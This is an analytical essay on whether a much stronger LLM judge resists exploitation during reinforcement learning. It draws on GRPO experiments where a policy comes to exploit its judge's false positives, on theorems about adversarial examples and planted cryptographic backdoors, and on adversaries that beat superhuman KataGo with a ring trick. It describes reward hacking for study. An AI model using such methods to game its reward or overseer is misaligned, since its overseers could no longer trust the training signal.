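# Whether a judge far stronger than the policy is effectively unexploitable

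## The question and the two arguments

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by trial and error. The model writes answers, something scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score a board game or run a set of software tests, but no such program exists for essays or summaries, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. The judge makes mistakes, and training rewards an answer that scores well because of a mistake just as it rewards a good one. People disagree about whether this problem disappears, for practical purposes, when the judge is far more capable than the model being trained.

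Wang (2026) ran a small version of this loop in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. The policy, which is the model being trained, had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and wrote eight answers to each problem from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The judge, a separate model with fixed weights, read the problem and one answer at a time, without the reference solution. Its prompt ended "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward was a number between 0 and 1 that rose as the judge leaned more towards Yes. The policy was updated with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average from each of the eight rewards and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. Each step used eight problems, for a total of 64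 answers, and runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

In one of those problems, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy's answer was right until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, which has about five times as many parameters as the policy, scored the answer 0.82 and so accepted it. Accepting a bad answer is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts.

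Suppose for simplicity that the judge gives only 1 or 0. If it accepts two right answers and one wrong one out of eight, GRPO gives all three the same push, about +1.3 after normalization. If the policy cannot solve the problem and the judge accepts a single wrong answer, that answer gets about +2.6. If the judge rejects all eight, the rewards are equal and there is no push. A false positive therefore gets the largest push on problems that are too hard for the policy, where it may be the only answer accepted. The policy is exploiting the judge when such pushes raise the false-positive rate during training.

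Detecting exploitation requires a second standard of quality, because the judge's scores rise whether the answers improve or the policy is exploiting the judge. Training optimizes the proxy reward, and the separate standard is the gold reward. In Wang's case, a program computes the gold reward by comparing the final number with the reference answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies open-ended instructions, for which no such program exists. It uses a reward model (a judge that outputs a number) with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and trains smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

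KL distance measures how far training has moved a policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability after training and its probability before. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Its KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for the best of 8 and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

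### What "far stronger" can mean

People who call a judge stronger often mean that it has more parameters, which are the easiest thing to count. They may also mean that it is better at the task itself, is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or uses more computation on each verdict. These properties tend to rise together, but not reliably enough to use one as a measure of another.

The usual measure of judging skill is AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Wang measured the AUC of several judges on answers from the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, before it was trained against any judge. A Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters reached 0.844, while a Llama judge of the same nominal size reached 0.762. The Llama judge scored only 0.003 higher than an OLMo judge with about 1 billion parameters, which reached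 0.759.

Size and solving skill also do not determine how well a model judges. The smallest judge in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, and a judge with 1.5 billion solved 60.5%. But on the larger policy's answers, the smaller judge had a slightly higher AUC, 0.702 against 0.677. Wang gives no error bar for that difference, so it is best read as a tie, but even a tie means that the larger judge's size and higher solve rate did not make it better at judging those answers.

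A judge's AUC depends partly on the policy whose answers it reads, so an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the policy changes. Wang paired four judges with both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the better policy's answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's AUC dropped from 0.740 to 0.677.

The amount of computation per verdict explains some of the rest. Wang's judges answer Yes or No in one word, without writing out any reasoning first. A model with 7 billion parameters can very probably add 5, 8 and 28 if it writes the sum down, so the false positive in the pictures problem may be due more to the format of the verdict than to a lack of skill. The same model with time to reason, or several copies checking each other's work, could be a stronger judge with no more parameters.

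"Capability gap" is therefore vague without a stated measure. A judge can have sixteen times as many parameters as the policy but a much smaller advantage in spotting that policy's mistakes.

### What "effectively unexploitable" can mean

On the strictest reading, an unexploitable judge has no false positives. Learned judges easily fail this test. Wang's best judge has about fifteen times as many parameters as the smaller policy, but at a threshold that accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, it also accepted 16% of the wrong ones before any training.

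On a more interesting reading, the errors exist but the policy never finds them within the training run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, gives the example of a program that learns to play Go. The reward for winning ultimately depends on a physical computer, so in principle the program could win by breaking into it. But that strategy can be so far from ordinary play that it is "effectively unreachable".

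This kind of protection can be strong. A run of 150 steps with 64 answers per step produces 9,600 answers. If the policy's propensity to write some fatal pattern (how often it writes the pattern before training) is one in a million and stays there, the chance that the pattern appears even once is about 1%. At one in a thousand, it appears about ten times. An error is reachable if the policy produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. The policy's exposure to an error, which is propensity times false-positive rate, roughly indicates whether the error is reachable.

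The loosest reading lets the policy find some errors as long as the loss of true quality stays small. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in March 2023, takes a similar position on machine learning in general. It counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to catastrophic effect, even if people can still trick it out of an extra 10% in a trade.

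A judge can make errors that do only limited harm. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to true quality plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for luck, but true quality keeps rising with the score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of any expected gain in score is a gain in true quality, however hard one selects. But in experiments with their own reward models, gold reward eventually fell.

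A single wrong answer that the judge accepts refutes the strictest reading, but not the other two. Refuting the claim that the policy never finds the judge's errors requires showing that the false-positive rate rises because training rewards false positives. Refuting the loosest reading also requires showing that this hurts the gold reward.

### The existence argument

The case against relying on a stronger judge runs as follows.

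1. A learned judge has limited size and limited training data, while the set of possible answers is practically endless. Somewhere in that set are bad answers that the judge scores as highly as good ones.
2. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever the reason for the score.
3. Training that runs long enough brings the policy to some of these bad answers, by luck or along a path of answers with gradually rising scores.
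4. On some tasks a bad answer of this kind is easier for the policy to write than a good one, so once it appears, it spreads.
5. Training against any fixed learned judge therefore ends in exploitation if it goes on long enough.

The first premise has the most evidence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* offers as a best guess that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every contemporary machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. The longest record comes from image classifiers. In early 2023 the best of them correctly labelled 91.0% of the photographs in a standard test. When an attacker could change the pixels by an amount too small for people to see, a leading defence could guarantee the right label for only 54.6%. The essay also cites evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and argues from it that the most capable systems of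 any given time may be especially vulnerable. If that holds for judges, choosing a more capable one may be a poor way to prevent exploitation.

FAR.AI states the second premise even more bluntly, saying that when one model supplies the training signal for another, exploiting the first model "is part of the training objective". The premise therefore doesn't assume that the policy wants to cheat.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* adds an argument about information. A policy can collect unlimited fresh scores from its judge, but the judge's knowledge of what people want comes from a limited stock of human labels, which it cannot add to. The essay applies this even to a judge that keeps training against the policy. Its author expects such a judge to resist exploitation for a while, then fail as optimization grows stronger. A fixed judge is more vulnerable, and although more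 capability may help it generalize from its labels, it would still have to guess where they don't settle what people want.

None of this yet shows that if an error exists, training will find it. That is the third premise, the discovery step, and research on adversarial attacks doesn't establish it. An attacker on an image classifier is trying to break it and often has a copy of its weights, whereas a policy in training receives only scores. FAR.AI concedes that in practice the adversary may be only "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights).

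An unintelligent search process can still make a lot of progress toward fooling the judge, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning starts each step from where the last one ended, so an answer that was extremely rare at the beginning can be common a hundred steps later, whereas best-of-n sampling always draws from the same starting policy and a one-in-a-million answer stays that rare. Second, the reward is often graded. In a loop like Wang's, a hesitant No scores higher than a firm No, so an answer that almost convinces the judge gets some reward, and the policy can approach a false positive gradually.

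Whether such a path exists depends on the particular judge and policy. If every partial version of a trick scores worse than an honest attempt, training pushes the policy back towards honest attempts, and the trick can go undiscovered for the whole run.

### The reachability argument

The opposing case starts from that last possibility.

1. An update acts directly only on answers that the policy has written. A false positive that never comes up does no harm.
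2. In a finite run the policy writes a finite number of answers, and its skill and habits limit what they look like.
3. A judge far more capable than the policy recognises nearly every bad answer of the kinds that this policy writes. Its remaining errors concern answers that the policy cannot write, or hardly ever does.
4. The few false positives that do occur are too scattered to form a pattern that training could strengthen.
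5. For the length of the run, and for a policy of this ability, true quality therefore suffers little or not at all.

The idea that an overseer should outclass the agent it trains is older than language-model judges. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano built it into his proposals for training AI systems. A human supervises a weak system, then uses copies of it as assistants while supervising its successor, and the process repeats. The aim is to keep the overseer smarter than the system it is training. Christiano reasoned that if the overseer knows more than the agent about what is good, then predicting the overseer's rating is the same problem for the agent as predicting true quality.

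In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B rates the output of a weak agent A. Suppose that B's rating is an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot tell whether B's rating is too high or too low. Then, from A's perspective, maximizing the rating is the same as maximizing the true value.

More recent work treats the gap between judge and policy as the quantity to measure. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues (2026), who write that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who model the success of oversight as a function of the gap in Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Neither guarantees that a wide gap makes a judge safe. Wang contrasts them with what he calls the judge account, which holds that the judge's own quality determines how fast and how far exploitation goes,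 regardless of how much stronger the judge is than the policy.

The argument depends mainly on inferring, from the judge's greater capability, that its remaining errors lie outside what the policy produces. We can call this inference the out-of-reach step. There are at least three reasons to doubt it.

Christiano and Arbital both describe how a weaker agent can know something about its own answer that a stronger overseer does not. In Christiano's example, an agent can copy an existing image with a few changes, while an overseer who wants to be sure that the result is original has to compare it with every existing image. In Arbital's Sudoku example, the agent hands over a partly filled grid and the overseer must work out whether any full solution fits it. Being smarter helps the overseer with such checks, but it still has more work to do than the agent. Christiano's remedy was to let the overseer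 see how the agent arrived at its answer. Wang's judges, however, see only the written solution and not the computation behind it.

Arbital's condition concerns what the agent can predict, but reinforcement learning does not require the policy to predict anything. The policy varies its answers, the judge scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A policy far too weak to work out where its judge errs can still produce an answer that exploits an error by chance, and GRPO will reinforce it. The judge would therefore have to be efficient relative to the policy and the training process together, which is much harder when the process gets thousands of tries.

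The last and simplest doubt is about the out-of-reach step, which assumes that outputs that fool a strong judge are hard to write. Some surely are, such as a long proof with a subtle flaw. But a capable model can also have a crude blind spot that any policy can exploit, as with the answer "31", which took no sophistication to write.

Two facts support the step: a weak policy's bad answers are mostly bad in ordinary ways, and a better judge catches more of them. All four judges that Wang tried on both policies were better at telling wrong answers from right ones when the answers came from the weaker policy. If a judge misses only a small fraction of the ordinary mistakes, and misses them in no consistent pattern, training has little to exploit.

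The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, because the existence argument is about training without end and the reachability argument is about one run with one policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* accepts a version of both: patching a reward function is "obviously doomed" in the limit of infinite optimization power, but "the limit may be very far away". The practical disagreement is about how far away it is, and experiments can provide evidence on that. If a judge is clearly better than its policy at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the false-positive rate still climbs and the gold reward falls, the out-of-reach step has failed for that judge and policy. If researchers know of an answer that fools the judge, but the policy never uses it during a long training run, the discovery step has failed, at least for that amount of training.

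## What theory says about errors that exist but cannot be found

The existence argument requires that the judge has errors and that a search reaches them. Theorems about both come from research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Some show that errors lie close to nearly every input. Others address whether an attacker with limited computing power can find errors, which depends on the kind of error.

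### Why rare errors are close to most inputs

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a share e = 1% of strings of n = 10,000 random bits. For any string x, let d(x) be the smallest number of bits one must flip to reach a string the judge gets wrong, and let m be the average of d(x) over all strings. A short derivation gives an upper bound on m.

1. Flipping one bit of x changes d(x) by at most 1.
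2. If the bits are independent, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how often d(x) falls far below its average. The probability that d(x) ≤ m − t is at most exp(−2t²/n).
3. Set t = m. The condition becomes d(x) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when x is itself an error. That has probability e, so e ≤ exp(−2m²/n).
4. Solving for m gives m ≤ √(n ln(1/e)/2).

With these numbers, the average distance is at most about 152 flips. The same inequality, applied to distances above the average, implies that 99% of all strings are within about 303 flips of an error. Two random strings differ in about 5,000 places, so 303 flips is a small change.

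Suppose, for example, that a judge of 10,000-bit strings errs on those with at least 5,117 ones, which make up about 1% of the total. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of only 50, so a typical string has close to 5,000 ones and is about 117 flips from an error, or 1.2% of its length. In strings of 100 bits, the top 1% starts about 12 ones above the middle, so a typical string is about 12% of its length from an error. The distance is relatively smaller in longer strings because the number of ones varies less relative to length.

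The derivation assumes that the bits are independent, that distance is the number of flipped bits, and that the judge makes some errors. It assumes nothing about how the judge works or what its errors look like.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results of this kind for image classifiers. One applies to any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. For an image drawn at random from such a class, the probability is at least 1 − 2U exp(−k²/n) that the classifier either already mislabels it or can be made to by changing at most k of its n pixels. U is the peak density of the class relative to that of a class spread evenly over all possible images. If the class is itself spread evenly, U is 1, and changing 230 of 10,000 pixels is enough for 99% of images.

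Real data are far from evenly spread, so U can be enormous. Suppose only 2^5,000 of the 2^10,000 possible strings are meaningful answers. Then U is 2^5,000, and the formula gives no guarantee until k exceeds about 5,888, which is more than the distance between two random strings. Written language is highly redundant in this way, so the theorem implies very little about judges that read text.

Shafahi and colleagues drew a similar lesson from comparing enlarged pictures of handwritten digits with small colour photographs that had about the same number of pixel values. The photographs, which are more varied, were much easier to attack. They concluded that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions, and that the question in their title is "ill-posed".

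Their definition also fits judges badly because it counts any nearby input with a different label as an adversarial example, even if the new label is right. Changing one digit can turn a correct arithmetic solution into a wrong one, and a judge should then change its verdict. The string example counts only wrong verdicts, which are what matter for a reward.

### An error next to every input that nobody can find

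*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) distinguishes the share of inputs that are errors from the distance between a typical input and the nearest error. Errors can be very rare even when a typical input is close to one, although the string example makes the two quantities look closely related.

A judge could be right about every string except those whose first 128 bits match one secret key. Its errors would make up 2^−128 of all strings, or about 3 in 10^39, and the chance that a trillion random strings include one would be about 3 in 10^27. Yet a random string already matches about half of the key, so the nearest error is only 64 bit flips away on average. That is closer than the 117 flips for the judge that errs on 1% of strings.

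This protection depends on an all-or-nothing verdict. If the judge's score rose with each matching bit, anyone could flip the 128 bits one at a time, keep the flips that raised the score, and have the whole key after 128 tries. The protection also depends on keeping the judge's code private, because anyone who read the code could copy the key.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, removed the need for private code. Their construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. A private key produces a short signature for a message, and a public key checks it. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier's output changes to whatever the builder wants. Whoever holds the private key can therefore make the classifier err on any input by replacing a small part of it. Without that key, no efficient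 algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even given the altered classifier's full description. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

If the original classifier had no errors, the altered one has an error next to every input, but nobody without the key can find any. So even when there is an error next to every input, which is much more than the existence argument assumes, a search may not succeed. But someone has to plant such errors deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast them with natural adversarial examples, which "can potentially be exploited by anyone".

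### What attackers with limited computation can do

It is harder to say whether limited computing power stops an attacker in less contrived cases. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody have co-written proofs on both sides of the question.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a result that favours the attacker. It assumes that the parts of an input are statistically independent, that distance is the number of parts changed, and that the classifier already errs on a share µ of inputs. The attacker cannot look inside the classifier but can query it, look up the true label of any input, and draw fresh inputs. Such an attacker can raise the error rate from µ to any higher level ρ below 1. The attack runs in polynomial time (roughly, its running time grows as a power of the input's length, not exponentially) and changes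 at most (2/µ)√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ))) parts on average, where n is the number of parts in the input. This bound is strong when µ is large. For the judge that errs on 1% of strings and a target error rate of 99%, however, it allows 46,000 changes to a string of only 10,000 bits, so it does not limit the attack.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, found a much better attack. Their algorithm goes through the string from left to right. At each bit it draws many random completions to estimate the chance that the finished string will be an error. For the 1% judge, that chance starts at 1%. The algorithm sets the bit to the best choice if doing so would multiply the chance by at least about 1.03, or if the bit already there would cut it by the same factor. Otherwise it leaves the bit alone. The chance never falls to zero, so the finished string is always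 an error. If the estimates are exact, the average number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/e)), or about 303, which is twice the bound on the distance to the nearest error.

The estimates make the attack's running time grow as a power of 1/e, so it is practical against a judge that errs on 1% of strings but infeasible against the secret key, where it would take around 10^38 random completions to see a single success. Searching only near the original string fails even against the 1% judge. Flipping 152 random bits in a string with 5,000 ones has a chance below one in 10^20 of reaching 5,117 ones. Etesami and colleagues proved that methods which query only nearby strings, or which fix all their queries in advance, can need exponentially many queries.

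In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved a result that favors the defender. They started with any classifier that has a small ordinary error rate α but that an attacker with unlimited computation can fool much more often. They then changed the task so that every input carries a signature, and let the classifier reject inputs with invalid signatures. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge signatures by trying them all, so it is as successful as before. An efficient attacker cannot forge them, so it can raise the error rate above α by only a negligible amount, even when allowed to change a constant fraction of the bits in a long input. The proof assumes secure signature schemes with short signatures.

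A second construction in the same paper uses a classifier that cannot reject inputs. It makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and efficient attackers almost never fool it, but an unlimited attacker can fool it on half of all inputs. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If there is a real gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can do, and the inputs are easy to generate, then some problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) must be hard to solve even in typical cases. They claim only that such a learning task exists, and leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have the same protection.

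The two sets of results don't conflict, because the 2018 attack requires the parts of the input to be independent, and a signature depends on the message it signs. The defender's theorem also leaves the ordinary errors unchanged, since α is the rate at which the classifier fails with no attacker present.

### From altered inputs to sampled answers

Unlike these attackers, a policy in training writes whole answers rather than altering a given one within a budget of changes, and it earns reward for each answer the judge accepts. Its search therefore depends on the share of its own answers that are false positives, and the distance from an ordinary answer to an error has no direct bearing. If the answers were random strings, a run of 9,600, the size of Wang's shorter runs, would meet about 96 errors of the 1% judge and none of the errors behind the secret key, even though the latter are closer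 to ordinary answers.

This makes a more accurate judge more useful than the geometry suggests. If the share of errors falls from 1% to one in a million, the bound on the average distance to the nearest error rises only from 152 flips to 263, which barely hinders someone who can alter inputs at will. But for a sampler, the expected number of errors in 9,600 draws falls from 96 to 0.01. The concentration theorems therefore only weakly support the claim that training will find a strong judge's errors.

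Similar reasoning appears in research on reinforcement learning that measures how often a starting model produces the best answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, training takes a very large number of samples when the starting model rarely produces the answer that earns the reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines a model's coverage, which is roughly the number of samples it needs to produce one optimal answer. The best of N samples misses the optimum with probability at most the coverage divided by N. Both results are about good answers, but they also apply to a false positive that earns full reward, because training rewards it just as much. For the secret key, the coverage would be above 10^38.

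However, coverage changes during training because the samples come from the policy as it learns, so a rare error can become common. The attack by Etesami and colleagues gives a sense of how few changes this could take. They proved a version for sequences in which each part depends on the parts before it, as when a language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time. If 1% of a policy's 300-token answers are false positives, an attacker with exact estimates can make every answer a false positive by overriding an average of at most 53 tokens per answer.

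Reinforcement learning makes tokens more likely when they tend to lead to acceptance, but it does not override any. Unlike the theorem's attacker, it has no access to the truth, so it pushes the policy towards acceptance in general, and towards errors only where they are the easier way to gain acceptance.

Theorems about reward functions show the same dependence on what a policy can reach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats a proxy reward as hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If every stationary policy (every fixed rule for choosing actions in each situation) is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all the same. If only a finite set is available, a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, under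 a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states in corrected form. A training run visits a finite number of policies, one per update, but the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, not that the judge at hand is one.

The reachability argument needs a reason why a more capable judge's errors should be hard to find, and none of these results supplies one. None of the theorems makes any assumption about the judge's capability. In the theorems of Garg and Goldwasser, the hardness comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a neural network only four layers deep can carry out a suitable signature check, so a tiny judge can have this protection while a huge one lacks it. The protection also holds against any efficient attacker, however skilled, whereas the reachability argument relies on the policy being weak.

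The larger difficulty is that a policy can run into many of a judge's errors without searching for them. Wang's best judge, for example, accepted 16% of wrong answers before any training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO training with such a judge, assuming that all wrong answers are alike. The direction of training depends on J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. Wang's judge accepted 80% of right answers, so its J is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. A judge with many easily found errors can therefore still train the policy in the right direction.

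But the judge's false-positive rate can vary between kinds of wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 95% of the wrong answers that follow a particular pattern. For a policy that chooses between that pattern and right answers, J is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so the judge accepts the pattern more often than right answers. This can happen even when the average false-positive rate is low. No theorem about how hard errors are to find rules it out either, because a policy that already writes the pattern occasionally doesn't have to search for it.

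## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weaker opponents

Some of the clearest experiments on whether a more capable system's errors are harder to find come from the board game Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, by a margin that ratings can measure, and researchers have trained other programs to look for their mistakes.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a group with no liberties left comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

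KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then uses the network to look ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. In 2022, KataGo played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

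In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat the strongest KataGo network they could confidently rate. They kept the weights of this victim network frozen while the adversary trained. This study is separate from Wang's work on judges.

1. The adversary's network started with random weights. It was much smaller than the victim's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.
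2. It played game after game against the victim and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
3. When it looked ahead, it queried the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
4. A beginner would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. The adversary therefore started against an early, weak version and moved to a harder one each time its win rate passed a threshold. By the end it faced the final network with 131,072 visits.

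The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, since a game ends when both players pass. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule against early passing.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program and produced an adversary that used a different strategy. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo and less than 2% as many games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where KataGo takes over an hour per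 move on good consumer hardware.

The same adversary loses to ordinary people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which probably hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it win many more games.

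### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the stones in the middle, and someone who has played for a few months might see this. But KataGo often doesn't respond to the threat until the adversary is about to fill the ring's last liberties and capture it.

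For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network without the network detecting when it has returned to its starting point, so the same liberties are counted several times. In an experiment consistent with this idea, changing the colour of one stone in a real position broke the ring. The best next moves stayed the same and the score changed by at most a point, but the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically.

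People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, without computer help. He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones and won each time, even though a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any human or machine.

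### Three defences and their new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence: since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, initially 0.08%, has started from hand-picked positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. For the third, the researchers trained a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain KataGo's trouble with large rings, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

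The defended KataGo networks no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results:

| Victim | Trick | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
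| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against the ninth adversary | Ring | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against a newcomer | Ring | under 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | about 470% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the "gift" trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine reproduces the trick by hand against KataGo playing without search.

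The transformer result is weaker evidence that attacks take little compute. Training the new attacker took only 563 days on one graphics processor, but it started from the original adversary, which had already taken 2,223. The result does show that the ring problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. The arms race made attacks harder at high visits, but it also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo from which it had started.

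All but one of the successful attacks in the table used some form of ring. KataGo's developer confirmed that the newcomer's attack and the attack on the transformer did, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the project. The rings differ in ways that hardly matter to a person, but a program that had learned to handle some of them still failed on others. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

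They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore work, but nobody has shown that it does.

There is little later evidence. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested two networks against the original adversary in 720 games each, and the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost to the ring strategy less often than the purely convolutional one. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that deliberately chaotic play now beats the top programs even when they get nine extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was making a remark, not reporting a test. Neither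 source shows whether the newest KataGo networks would withstand an adversary trained specifically against them.

### Average and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is how well a system performs against the opponents or inputs it usually meets. Worst-case strength is how well it performs against the most damaging ones, which in practice means the worst that an attacker can find within a given budget. Elo ratings measure average-case strength. They rank all players on a single scale, so if KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary, KataGo should beat the adversary.

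By Wang and colleagues' rough estimates, KataGo at 512 visits is over 600 Elo points above the best human. The former champion Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points above GnuGo, an old program that still ranks several grades above the adversary. KataGo therefore loses to a program at least 2,600 points weaker. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker side wins about three games in ten million.

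Handicaps also show how much the ring trick helps a human player. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). In the second game he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won by 4.5 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In ordinary play, then, the best human needs a handicap of about two stones against KataGo, while Pelrine, using the ring trick, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win.

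The Go results are evidence against inferring that a weaker opponent can't find a more capable system's errors. That inference failed in Go despite an enormous gap in playing strength. The adversary didn't need to understand Go well, because the training process found the error.

Greater capability did remove some errors. A KataGo version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random legal moves. The final version lost at most 45% of its games to the best of several such crude strategies, and with as few as four visits it resisted all of them. But the adversary that used the ring trick, which was trained against the final version, did poorly against a very early one, apparently because the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones.

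The ring weakness also went undiscovered for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it this way. Even a great deal of ordinary play did not reveal a reliable way to beat KataGo, but training an adversary against it did. Whether a language model in training learns to exploit its judge therefore depends largely on whether it is more like KataGo's ordinary opponents or more like the adversary.

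### Which differences matter for a frozen judge

In one respect the policy clearly resembles the adversary: each update builds on whatever has worked so far against one fixed model.

The amount of search differs only in degree. The adversary played about a million games, roughly a hundred times the number of answers in a 9,600-answer run like those on school mathematics. Halfway through training, the adversary was still switching from an earlier trick to the ring, and it began to beat KataGo running with heavy search only near the end. A run a hundred times shorter would probably have missed the ring, but large commercial runs need not be that short.

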